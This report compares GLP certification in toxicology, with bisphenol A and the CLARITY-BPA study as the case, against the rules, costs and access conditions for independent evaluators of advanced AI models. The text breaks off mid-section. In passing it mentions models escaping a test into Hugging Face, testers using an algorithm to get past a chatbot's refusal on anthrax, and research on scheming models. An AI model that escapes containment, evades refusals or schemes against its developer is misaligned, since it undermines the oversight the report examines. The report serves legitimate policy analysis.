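A university laboratory without GLP can publish a toxicity study, and the study can still reach a regulator because independent research is formally exempt from GLP. The regulator then decides how much weight to give it. An agency with hundreds of studies on one chemical can't rely on all of them equally, and agencies have often given more weight to studies from certified laboratories. A study given little weight barely affects the limit the agency sets.

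The best-documented example is bisphenol A (BPA), which manufacturers use in hard plastics and the linings of food cans. Small amounts pass into food. According to the US National Toxicology Program's page *CLARITY-BPA Program*, 93% of Americans aged six and over had detectable BPA in their urine in 2003–04. BPA acts like a weak form of the hormone oestrogen. Regulators still disagree about how much of it people can safely swallow, and part of the disagreement is over whose studies should count.

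### How a reliability score favours certified studies

Toxicologists usually rate a study's reliability before they weigh its results. The established method in European chemicals regulation is named after Klimisch, who introduced it with co-workers in 1997. *Evaluating reliability and risk of bias of in vivo animal data* lists its four categories: reliable without restrictions, reliable with restrictions, not reliable, and not assignable. The top category is mainly for studies that follow an accepted test guideline, "preferably performed according to GLP", as quoted in *Assessing dose–response relationships for endocrine disrupting chemicals (EDCs)*.

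The word "preferably" allows an uncertified study to receive the top rating. In practice, according to *A proposed framework for the systematic review and integrated assessment (SYRINA)*, certified guideline studies get a higher rating by default, because the method focuses on how a study is reported and gives assessors little guidance on anything else. The same paper says there is no evidence that GLP studies are less biased. It lists the European Chemicals Agency, the FDA and the OECD among the bodies that have promoted the method.

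Suppose a university finds changes in rats' brains using a technique that isn't in any official guideline, while a CRO weighs the organs of similar rats using a method that has been in the guidelines for decades. The CRO's study would normally start in the top category and the university's in the second or lower, whichever technique was more likely to detect harm. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, the company that submits the data often scores the studies itself, so a manufacturer may be rating its own study against an academic one that threatens its product.

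A later scheme called SciRAP (Science in Risk Assessment and Policy) scores studies on their methods and on how fully they are reported. For animal studies it has 30 criteria for reporting and 18 for methods. *Assessment of the endocrine disrupting properties of bisphenol AF*, which applied SciRAP to a chemical relative of BPA, counted a study as reliable if it scored at least 75 out of 100 on methods, partially reliable from 60 to 74, and unreliable below that. An academic study can in principle score as high as a certified one. The score still depends on judgement, and in the bisphenol AF assessment a single reviewer scored each study.

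### Two certified studies against hundreds of others

The dispute over BPA became a dispute about GLP when 36 scientists, most of them at universities, objected that the FDA and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had declared BPA safe at current exposures based mainly on two industry-funded GLP studies (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2008, *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*). Rochelle Tyl had directed both studies at RTI, a research institute in North Carolina. The agencies had given much less weight to hundreds of academic and government studies that reported harm at low doses, primarily, the critics said, because the laboratories had not followed GLP.

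They argued that GLP requires a laboratory to keep good records but not to choose a sensitive test. In their view, academic research has better safeguards, since scientists compete for grants, other experts review their papers, and other laboratories try to repeat their results. They also complained that the FDA seemed to have assessed each paper separately, without asking whether other studies had confirmed it. This matters a great deal for small laboratories, because their evidence typically consists of many modest studies that are persuasive only together, whereas a contractor's study of thousands of animals can look convincing by itself.

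Myers and colleagues did not want to abolish GLP for industry. They wanted agencies to stop treating it as a sign of better science, and they had an example of a government panel that did not treat it that way. Experts convened by the National Toxicology Program had rejected two earlier certified studies of BPA as unusable, because the animals had shown no response even to a known synthetic oestrogen, which the laboratories had included to check that the experiment worked. (Tyl later answered that one of the critics, Frederick vom Saal, had recommended the dose, and that nobody had replicated the effect it was supposed to produce.)

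### The case for giving certified studies more weight

Tyl (2009) replied in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* that the two kinds of study serve different purposes. Exploratory research looks for possible hazards, often with few animals and new measurements. A guideline study tests whether a chemical causes recognized harm at realistic doses, with enough animals to give a fairly reliable answer. Vom Saal's laboratory had reported enlarged prostates in groups of six or seven male mice, whereas Tyl's mouse study had 28 animals of each sex per group in each generation. Many of the academic studies had also injected BPA or delivered it through implants, but people mostly swallow it, and the gut and liver then inactivate over 95% of it before it reaches the general circulation.

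These reasons to discount a study have nothing to do with certification. If Tyl is right about them, even a regulator that ignored GLP would have given many of the academic studies little weight. The German Society of Toxicology's advisory committee also agreed with her on the science. In its review, *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards*, the committee found the criticism of the guideline studies unjustified and noted that larger studies had failed to confirm some of the exploratory results.

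Tyl also described how academic findings can enter test guidelines. Researchers discover a new effect, several laboratories check that they can measure it consistently, and governments add the measurement to a guideline. She wrote that virtually all the newer measurements in the guidelines had started in exploratory research. Regulators occasionally use a measurement before it has been validated. The EPA based a risk assessment of phthalates, another group of plastics chemicals, on testosterone levels in foetal rats' testes because scientists already knew what low testosterone does to a foetus.

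The normal route can be very slow. In 1996 Congress told the EPA to adopt new tests for chemicals that interfere with hormones, and Myers and colleagues complained that the agency was already more than eight years late. A university group that found a new effect of BPA in 1998 could therefore have waited many years for a guideline to include it.

The two sides also disagreed about how many animals a study should use. Tyl said that the guidelines require at least 20 pregnant females per group. Myers and colleagues said that groups of more than 20 were often unnecessarily large, and that rules on animal research require university scientists to justify their group sizes statistically. A university committee could approve a large study if the calculation supported it, but a scientist who designs the smallest adequate experiment to satisfy the committee may produce a study that a regulator considers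 too small.

*Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments* (Becker, Janus and colleagues, 2009), the other main defence of GLP, came from officials of five American trade associations representing makers of chemicals, pesticides, oil products, detergents and groceries. They agreed that GLP should not be the only criterion and that agencies should consider every relevant study. They still thought certified studies deserved more weight, because a regulator can examine all the records and raw data and redo the analysis, whereas journal reviewers normally see only a summary.

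This is the strongest argument on their side, since an agency can't check figures it has never seen. But it is an argument for access to data, and GLP is an expensive way to provide that, because a laboratory can put its raw data online without employing a quality assurance unit. In a later letter, *Good Laboratory Practices* (2010), Becker, Janus and colleagues themselves welcomed the growing practice of publishing data alongside journal articles as a way for agencies to evaluate academic work. Online data would not show whether somebody had left out animals with inconvenient results, so independent inspection during the study still helps there.

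By this point the two sides were closer than their tone suggested. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009), in *Good Laboratory Practices*, said they had never challenged the original purpose of GLP. They rejected the extra credit regulators gave studies for following it. Neither side proposed that regulators consider only GLP studies. For a university without GLP, though, the amount of extra credit can matter almost as much as a formal ban on non-GLP studies would.

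### A quarrel about the age of some mice

The 2010 exchange tested the claim that certified laboratories keep better records. In *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices*, vom Saal and Myers (2010) pointed out that Tyl had given three different ages at death for one group of male mice: about 14 weeks in the original paper, 18 in her reply to the critics, and 24 in her testimony to an FDA hearing. The discrepancy mattered because Tyl had used the mice's age to explain why their prostates were unusually heavy. If the prostates were instead diseased or badly dissected, the study could not show that BPA left them unharmed.

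Tyl (2010), in *Good Laboratory Practices*, replied that the original figures were approximate and that she had since published the ages in detail. FDA auditors had also spent 11 days at RTI in spring 2009 reviewing the records of her rat and mouse studies and reported no findings against them.

The critics were right that GLP had not prevented confusion over a basic fact in the published paper and the testimony. But the FDA could investigate because RTI had kept the records, and few university laboratories could have provided similar ones. The audit was less useful on the critics' main complaint, that the mice and the measurements were too insensitive to detect low-dose effects, because an insensitive experiment with perfect records would also pass. Vom Saal and Myers mentioned in passing that research funded by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research,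 rarely follows GLP because it is costly. The work that received less weight for not following GLP therefore came mostly from scientists whose funding did not cover its cost.

### CLARITY-BPA, one set of rats for both sides

The academic studies had some influence even while the FDA declined to rely on them. In 2008 the National Toxicology Program expressed "some concern" about BPA's effects on the developing brain and prostate. Partly in response, it joined the FDA and the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences in a project to test BPA using academic and regulatory methods together. They called it CLARITY-BPA, for Consortium Linking Academic and Regulatory Insights on BPA Toxicity.

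One half was a two-year GLP study at the FDA's toxicology laboratory in Arkansas. The other half consisted of projects by 14 university scientists, including vom Saal and several of the other critics, who received animals or tissues from the same experiment. According to *Consortium-Based Science*, the university scientists also helped set the protocols for the whole study. They did not learn which samples came from dosed animals until they had finished their measurements, so they could not favour a result, even unconsciously.

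The FDA's staff gave pregnant rats BPA by mouth every day at one of five doses (2.5, 25, 250, 2,500 or 25,000 micrograms per kilogram of body weight). They then dosed the pups directly, either until weaning or for up to two years. One comparison group received the carrier liquid without BPA, and two others received a synthetic oestrogen to show whether the rats responded to hormones. The two-year BPA groups had 46 to 50 animals of each sex, plus another 20 to 26 for examination after one year. Together the groups had roughly 1,900 rats, far more than a university group could normally pay for, with or without GLP.

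The design removed several of the usual reasons for disagreement. Both halves used the same strain, feed, chemical and doses, and no company paid for the certified half. The main remaining difference was what each laboratory measured. The *NIEHS/FDA CLARITY-BPA research program update* adds that the FDA laboratory checked the animals' housing for stray BPA, which earlier guideline studies of BPA had not done.

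The National Toxicology Program reported on the certified half in 2018 and found no clear, consistent pattern of harm, particularly below the top dose. But 22% of the females dosed at 2.5 micrograms until weaning had malignant mammary tumours by the end of the study, compared with 6% of undosed females. The programme doubted that BPA was responsible, because neither higher doses nor lifelong dosing produced more tumours. BPA may have caused some changes in the female reproductive tract and the male pituitary gland at 25,000 micrograms. The higher dose of synthetic oestrogen had several clear effects in females, so the rats were not simply insensitive to hormones.

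The academic researchers reached a very different conclusion. *Data integration, analysis, and interpretation of eight academic CLARITY-BPA studies* (2020) reports effects on the brain, prostate, urinary tract, ovary, mammary gland and heart, many of them at the lowest dose. Often the effect did not grow steadily with the dose. Toxicologists conventionally treat this as a reason for doubt, but hormones can produce such patterns. With so many measurements, some differences would appear by chance, but according to the paper, different laboratories found that the low dose affected several organs in the same animals. This makes chance a less likely explanation for all of the effects, although it doesn't show that each change would harm a person.

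### How agencies read the two halves

The FDA commented first. In February 2018, in *Statement from Stephen Ostroff M.D., Deputy Commissioner for Foods and Veterinary Medicine*, Ostroff (2018) said that the agency's initial review of the certified half supported its view that authorized uses of BPA were safe. The report was still a draft, its outside review was two months away, and the university results had not been added. Ostroff promised a comprehensive review of all the data later, but the FDA had already publicly confirmed its position using only the certified half of a project designed to consider both.

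Ostroff also said that an integrated report would follow. The National Toxicology Program eventually published a compendium of the certified study and 19 academic papers, arranged by organ and explicitly not intended to integrate or interpret the findings. The two sides had shared the rats but had no agreed rule for what to conclude if their results differed, so each could keep citing the results it preferred. The project might have settled more if they had agreed on that rule before the first dose.

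The academic half was considered again under European law, because the European Commission had asked EFSA in 2016 to reassess BPA and take the CLARITY data into account. EFSA's experts, Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues (2023), assessed both halves in *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*. Three of the university projects had not yet appeared in journals, so the experts worked from the methods and raw data on the American government's website. The trade associations had presented this kind of access as an advantage of GLP.

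EFSA also changed how it rated studies. It wrote its criteria in advance, held a public consultation on them and sorted studies into three tiers according to how well they limited error and bias. An early version of the scoring tool put every animal study in the top or bottom tier. After EFSA revised the tool, its ratings matched expert judgement in 43 of 47 trial assessments. Tyl's mouse study, the basis of the previous limit, still counted as high quality, so EFSA did not have to downgrade the certified evidence to include the academic evidence.

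The outcome was a dramatic change in the tolerable daily intake, the amount that a person can consume every day for life without appreciable harm:

| Authority | Year | Nanograms per kg of body weight per day | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFSA | 2006 | 50,000 | Guideline studies over several generations of rodents |
| EFSA (temporary limit) | 2015 | 4,000 | Kidney weight in Tyl's mouse study |
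| EFSA | 2023 | 0.2 | Immune cells in mice |
| BfR, Germany | 2023 | 200 | BfR's own analysis of the toxicity data |

The cut from 4,000 to 0.2 nanograms is 20,000-fold. EFSA started from an increase in Th17 cells, immune cells involved in inflammation. It calculated a reference dose of 8.2 nanograms for people and divided this by 50 to allow for differences between mice and humans, differences among humans, and the chance that other effects occur at lower doses. The result is 0.16, rounded to 0.2.

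The Th17 result attracted most of the criticism, but other effects also supported a large cut. EFSA found effects on ovaries, sperm and uric acid at reference doses no more than seven times higher than the one for Th17 cells. If it had ignored Th17 cells, used the highest of those doses and still divided by 50, the new limit would have been about 1.1 nanograms, around 3,500 times lower than the old one.

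### The objections and the ban

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) rejected the new limit, partly because it doubted that the change in the mice's immune cells was harmful in itself or relevant to people. It derived its own limit of 200 nanograms. BeverageDaily's *'Bisphenol A in food is a health risk'* (2023) reported that this is 1,000 times higher than EFSA's new limit but 20 times lower than EFSA's previous one. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also formally disagreed with EFSA. Britain's Committee on Toxicity explains that EMA and EFSA differed over how much evidence is needed to show that an early biological change in an animal leads to disease in humans.

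These objections went beyond defending GLP. An agency could stop giving credit for certification and still discount most academic toxicology, because academics tend to study early changes and regulators want to see tumours, malformations or damaged organs. Critics also complained that nobody had independently confirmed the Th17 result, and that the raw data and protocol were unavailable. The complaint about replication was fair, because Myers and colleagues had themselves made replication their test of good science in 2008.

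Supporters of EFSA criticized EMA in return. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* said that nobody in CLARITY had measured Th17 cells, although EMA had argued that BPA did not affect them there. *The Conflict between Regulatory Agencies* (2024) praised EFSA for reviewing academic and guideline research together and urged other agencies to use the university half of CLARITY as well.

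In December 2024 the European Commission adopted a ban on BPA in materials that touch food, with transition periods for manufacturers. The new limit made a ban much easier to justify, because EFSA had concluded that average intake exceeded it hundreds of times or more in every age group. EFSA based this comparison on older intake estimates, but the gap was too large for that to change the conclusion. The new limit was not the only reason for the ban, since the EU had already restricted BPA in baby bottles in 2011, when EFSA's limit was still 50,000 nanograms.

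Regulators elsewhere have largely kept the older view. According to *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights*, regulators in North America, Australia and Asia have concluded that people take in less than 500 nanograms per kilogram a day and that this poses no significant risk. An intake just under that level would be about 2,500 times EFSA's limit. The regulators did not all review the evidence at the same time or for the same purpose, but new data alone can hardly explain a gap that large.

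### What certification would not have bought

If one of the university groups had spent the University of Kentucky's $623,000 on a GLP system before it studied BPA, regulators would have had better access to its records and less reason to doubt them, and its study would probably have received a higher Klimisch score. But a grant for compliance would have removed only one of the reasons for giving the study little weight. The test guidelines would still not have included its measurements, and its groups of six or seven mice would still have looked too small.

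EFSA, by contrast, gave academic studies much more influence without making GLP any cheaper. The universities did not need a quality assurance unit to gain that influence, although those in CLARITY benefited from animals that a certified laboratory had bred, dosed and documented at public expense. A rule for weighing evidence can therefore exclude laboratories that could afford GLP, and an authority can change that rule without spending anything on the laboratories. The same would be true if a regulator admitted AI evaluations from uncertified groups but nearly always preferred the certified ones when the two disagreed.

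## Who evaluates advanced AI models for official purposes, and what it costs them

An evaluation of an advanced AI model tests what the model can do or how it tends to behave, for example whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon. Developers do most of this testing, and government institutes, non-profit groups, other companies and universities do the rest. Some of it is official assessment, meaning that a law, regulator or government body requires, commissions or relies on it. None of the main forms of official assessment requires anything like GLP yet. Small evaluators already face other obstacles, mainly the cost of skilled staff and the need for a developer's permission to examine its model closely.

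### The testers and their resources

Britain has one of the best-staffed government testers. The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its parent department, DSIT, says the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. The government gave the institute's predecessor £100 million in 2023. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of its experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, and using their own algorithm when it refused. The institute has no powers over developers, so it can test unreleased models only if the developers agree.

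The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). IFP, a think tank that wants the centre to grow, puts its operating budget at $15 million. Jay Obernolte, a congressman who sponsors a bill to give the centre a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* page. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it test models before release, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced. NIST also lists a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, so outside groups can work with the centre. (A newer page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes a body with much the same job, which looks like CAISI under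 another name.)

The best-known independent groups are small specialists. METR measures how long and difficult a task a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, where a model secretly works against its developer, and also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Redwood Research studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood investigated when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and got into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

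Such groups have no reliable source of income. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropy as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that the largest developers pay into a common fund. A group that refuses developers' money to protect its independence may also face questions about its donors. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the twelve research organizations in the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, depend on donors and staff with close ties to the AI industry.

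Big consultancies have started to compete for this work. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Some press reports described Anthropic's share as a payment to Accenture, but the announcement mentions only investment in building capacity. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, about 13 times CAISI's operating budget, although the two sums pay for different things.

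Universities mostly contribute tests and published results. Academics design many of the benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring method) that others run, and they study models already on the market. Academic toxicologists play a similar role when official test guidelines use their measurements.

### Which evaluations count officially

| Who tests | How the result becomes official | Who controls access |
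|---|---|---|
| The developer | It reports the result to the European Commission's AI Office | The developer |
| An outside evaluator engaged by the developer | The developer submits any available report with its own | The developer, within the EU Code of Practice |
| The Commission or experts it appoints | The Commission uses the result to enforce the AI Act | The Commission |
| The British and American institutes | The result informs the government | The developer, unless anyone can download the model |
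| A group or university working independently | A developer or government body decides to use it | The developer, unless anyone can download the model |

The EU has the most detailed rules. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers to evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models, known in the Act as models "with systemic risk". The European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026. One way to comply is to follow the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice. The chairs who led the drafting expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 developers.

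A developer that signs the Code evaluates its own model and also engages independent external evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or safer, or the developer fails to find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In that second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The European think tank interface had recommended an exemption of this kind because there were so few evaluators.

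A stricter qualification standard could perversely make the second exception easier to use. If qualification became expensive, fewer evaluators would meet the standard, and a developer could more easily report that it had found none. The FDA, by contrast, doesn't excuse a drug company from a required rat study when every certified laboratory is busy.

The Code sets fairly mild conditions for evaluators. An evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk, experience testing models, suitable information security, and an agreement to protect any trade secrets it will see. The suggested qualifications for team members are alternatives such as a doctorate, relevant publications, equivalent experience, three years' work in the field, or having designed a published evaluation that is peer reviewed or widely used. Many academics would meet at least one of these, whereas a university toxicologist's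 publications don't help make a laboratory GLP-compliant.

The Code lets small and medium-sized developers give less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help finding and supporting outside evaluators. It makes no similar allowance for small evaluators, which must meet the same three conditions as a consultancy with thousands of employees. The conditions are flexible, however, since "appropriate" security could cost much less for a team that tests a public model than for one that handles an unreleased model.

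### When the Commission does the testing

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can also test a model itself when a developer's documents are not enough to show whether the developer complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. These tests are not a routine check before each release.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force in August, sets out how the Commission gets access to AI models for evaluation. The Commission decides what access it needs and sets a deadline. It can demand the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the source code, the computers the model runs on, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so the developer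 can't see what the evaluators try. Few outside evaluators could negotiate terms like these on their own.

An independent expert can do the testing on the European Commission's behalf. The Commission may advertise for experts and keep a standing list of them, choose members of the scientific panel directly, or use ordinary public procurement. It pays panel members for the tasks the AI Office gives them. This route is still new, as the panel held its first in-person meeting on 23 November 2026, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

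Before appointing an expert, the Commission looks at shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and at any contracts with AI developers, including developers that aren't under investigation, over at least the previous 12 months. These contracts don't automatically disqualify anyone, but a small evaluator that takes paid work from developers to survive may hurt its chances with the Commission. If it turns the work down, it may have no income while it waits for an appointment, whereas a professor on a university salary can wait more easily.

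The regulation's security requirement is easier to meet. The Commission checks whether an expert has proper security protocols or "has access to" them, so a two-person team could presumably use a university's or a partner's secure system instead of building one. Similarly, a British rule lets a GLP laboratory hire its quality assurance from outside.

In the United States, developers' agreements with CAISI are voluntary. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose how much third parties were involved in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

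### What an evaluation costs

Published costs mostly cover computing. The best example is *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), an academic project led from Princeton that tested nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The models worked as agents, taking a series of actions with software tools instead of just answering a question. Their 21,730 attempts at tasks cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 per attempt and roughly $4,400 per model.

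A university research group can afford that, but a serious risk assessment is likely to cost more per attempt, because models now work on tasks that would take a person a day or longer, and these use far more computing. At a hypothetical $50 per attempt, the same programme would cost nearly $1.1 million. An evaluator can run fewer attempts, but the results will be less certain.

Evaluators also don't know how much economizing is acceptable. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten government members, advises evaluators to balance thoroughness against cost and notes that third parties will often be short of resources. It leaves open whether a version of a test that uses less computing still counts as good practice. If regulators decided that it doesn't, small evaluators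 would suffer most.

Under the Code, a developer that engages an outside evaluator pays much of this cost because it has to provide adequate computing and engineering support. Similarly, the sponsor of a GLP study pays for the laboratory rats. An academic who studies a model independently has to find the money elsewhere, unless the developer offers free access.

Staff time probably costs more than computing in most small evaluations. The Code describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods. If a team has four people who each work 230 days a year and cost, at a guess, $200,000 a year, 20 days of their time costs about $70,000, not counting any months they spent designing the test. Such people are scarce, and the Code's chairs wrote that Britain's institute used its own headhunters, trips to California and unusually high pay for government work to compete for them.

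Many evaluations also need human baselines, which show how well or how fast skilled people do the same tasks. Without them, it is hard to tell whether a score of 10% is good or bad. For its *HCAST* (2025) tasks in software and related fields, METR collected 563 human attempts totalling more than 1,500 hours. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, that would cost about $150,000, nearly four times the computing bill for the whole Princeton project. Baselines in biology or weapons chemistry would need rarer experts and sometimes a laboratory.

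A baseline is like a fixed compliance cost. An evaluator that tests 15 models on the same tasks spends $10,000 per model on a $150,000 baseline, while one that tests a single model pays the full amount. But a baseline doesn't stay useful for as long as a GLP laboratory's archive room, because models improve until the tasks are too easy, or the tasks leak into their training data. Evaluators can also use each other's baselines, such as METR's published figures, whereas a GLP laboratory can't use another laboratory's quality assurance records.

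The cost of secure facilities is the hardest to estimate. Testing a public model may need only ordinary office security, but holding the weights of an unreleased model would require protection against state-backed thieves. Few evaluators would want that responsibility. Working on the developer's premises and equipment avoids most of the cost but makes the evaluator even more dependent on the developer.

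Public contracts give a rough idea of what buyers expect to pay for a larger programme. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, divided into six lots averaging around €1.5 million each. Five of the lots covered particular kinds of risk. A contract of that size would transform a small evaluator's finances, but bidding for EU contracts takes administrative work that large consultancies do routinely and an academic group may never have done.

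### Permission to test

A university that wanted to study BPA could buy some from a chemical supplier, and no manufacturer could stop it. A laboratory depends on the sponsor for an unreleased drug, but once a product is on sale, anyone with a licence and enough money can test it. The developers of most of the strongest AI models keep control of them even after release. Each model runs on its developer's computers, and users reach it through an interface that the developer can monitor, change or cut off.

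This limits what an outsider can find. Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, notes that external evaluators typically send questions through this interface and see only the answers, not the weights or the model's internal activity. They may therefore miss a dangerous ability that safety training hides, or be unable to tell why a model passed a test. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that some risks depend on how a developer uses models inside the company, which an interface doesn't show.

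Evaluators don't need the developer's consent to test a model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI was able to evaluate the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro this way in April 2026, and a university can do the same if it has enough computing power. Academic evaluators therefore have more freedom with downloadable models than with the closed models that regulators often worry about most.

A user who deliberately provokes harmful behaviour from a model may also break the developer's terms of service, and could lose the account or face a legal threat, risks that a toxicologist planning a rat study would not think of. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares AI testing with software security, where companies commonly invite outsiders to report flaws and promise not to punish those who follow the rules. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws,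 disclosure programmes with legal protection for good-faith testers, and a way to pass reports to every developer whose model might share a flaw. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, about a related workshop, also calls for legal protection.

The EU Code has since adopted part of the idea. Developers that sign it give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including a version with the fewest safety measures, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed. They must not train on evaluators' tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as those against disrupting the service or misusing personal data. Developers can normally delay publication of a finding by at most 30 business days.

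For academics, this may be the most useful provision in the Code, since it costs them little and doesn't require a contract. But it gives the developer a lot of discretion, since the developer publishes the criteria for applicants and decides how many evaluators are enough. Access comes after release, too late for the results to prevent a bad launch. The promise applies only to developers that have signed the Code.

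In September 2026 several heads of AI companies promised to go much further by embedding evaluators, giving outsiders long-term access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI offered desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Ten days later, according to Constantin, OpenAI was talking to groups including METR and Redwood but had named no partner and set no terms of access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the promises but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators did not get enough access or resources.

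Embedding is hard for a small group to staff, because its people may have to spend months inside one company. A group of ten that places three people with one developer has committed almost a third of its staff. A consultancy can hire more people for the job. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks each developer to embed several organizations with different expertise, which would allow specialists to take part. It also calls for funding that continues when an evaluator reaches unwelcome conclusions.

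The same letter would exclude any evaluator that has other significant business with the developer. Accenture looks like a poor choice by that test, because Constantin describes it as the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic seems uncomfortable with the arrangement. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding, neither of which exists yet on the scale required.

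Evaluators' dependence on access can also influence what they write. A CRO that annoys one sponsor can seek work from hundreds of others, but an AI evaluator has perhaps 5 to 15 possible clients, if the Code's chairs were right. Losing one would shrink its market by between 7% and 20%. Even an honest evaluator may choose gentler wording or drop a line of enquiry that the developer dislikes. CROs face a milder form of the same conflict of interest, which GLP addresses by requiring records that an inspector can check later.

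### The existing rules for evaluators

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In use, voluntary for developers | Evaluators' qualifications, access and resources |
| Regulation 2026/1755 | In force | How the Commission chooses its experts |
| AI Office scoring system | Under development | Evaluators' qualifications and independence |
| AEF-1 | Published December 2025, voluntary | Conditions for an independent evaluation |
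| International Network's guide | Published July 2026, voluntary | How to plan, run and document automated tests |

Most of these documents are about who may evaluate a model, whereas GLP lets a company test its own product but regulates how it does the work. An AI evaluator could be fully independent and still keep notes that nobody else could follow.

The closest match to GLP is the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Before they start, evaluators who follow it write down what they want to measure and prepare a protocol that covers the test items, the prompts and the scoring. If they change the protocol, they record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. If a computer grades the answers, they compare a sample of its grades with human judgements. Most of this resembles GLP, but the guide doesn't require an independent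 quality assurance unit, one person responsible for the whole evaluation, or an archive, and no inspector visits. The guide covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, most of the special problems of testing agents, and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous.

The Code requires rigorous evaluations that others could reproduce, but much less documentation than GLP, under which a laboratory has to keep all its raw data. Developers have to tell the AI Office how they ran each relevant evaluation and provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office can ask for more.

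AEF-1 is the evaluators' own attempt at a standard. Transluce, the non-profit that founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, describes it on its *Governance* page as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. The forum says early users of AEF-1 include METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. A checklist costs little to adopt, but nobody from outside inspects the organizations that use it.

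*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies several gaps in the standard. Its employment rule doesn't cover people who recently left an AI company or have a job offer from one. Evaluators must disclose that a developer's competitor owns them, but the standard doesn't explicitly ban that competitor from controlling them. Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard can't address evaluators' fear of losing future access. Probably no standard for evaluators could, because developers decide whom to invite back. Closing the other gaps would require stricter checks on staff and donors, which would be harder for a group of six people to administer than for a large one.

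The AI Office's scoring system could become the most important of these rules, since a low score might lead a developer to choose another evaluator. The Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organizations in July 2026. The European Commission's account, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, says that evaluators should have the right expertise and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants received the proposal positively but raised concerns and asked for clearer criteria on finances and management.

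The Office chose those participants for their experience of evaluating models or their published work on the subject. This is a sensible way to get good advice, but it means that established evaluators are helping to write the entry requirements for newcomers. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) made it easier for members of the Office's Network of Evaluators to apply. People joined that network by attending one of two earlier workshops and agreeing to be included, so membership does not certify quality. The scoring system will not apply to the experts the Commission appoints for its own tests, so an evaluator may have to meet two sets of criteria.

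The Office is now considering additional requirements for embedded evaluators and has planned a workshop for January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for the workshop asks whether there should be public grades of qualification, who should award them, and how to give evaluators credit for confidential work. Getting such credit is difficult for groups whose best reports have never been published, but granting it generously would favour groups to which developers have already given access.

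## What a conduct standard would cost AI evaluators, and whom it would shut out

A conduct standard for AI evaluations would govern how evaluators plan, run, check and record their tests, and leave the choice of tests to others. No authority yet requires one as strict as GLP, so anyone estimating its cost has to start from GLP's individual requirements and work out which of them software can meet.

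### GLP's requirements applied to an AI model

Suppose a university group tests whether a new model, working as an agent, can break into a copy of a company's computer network. The group gives the model 100 tasks with five attempts at each, and the results will go to a regulator.

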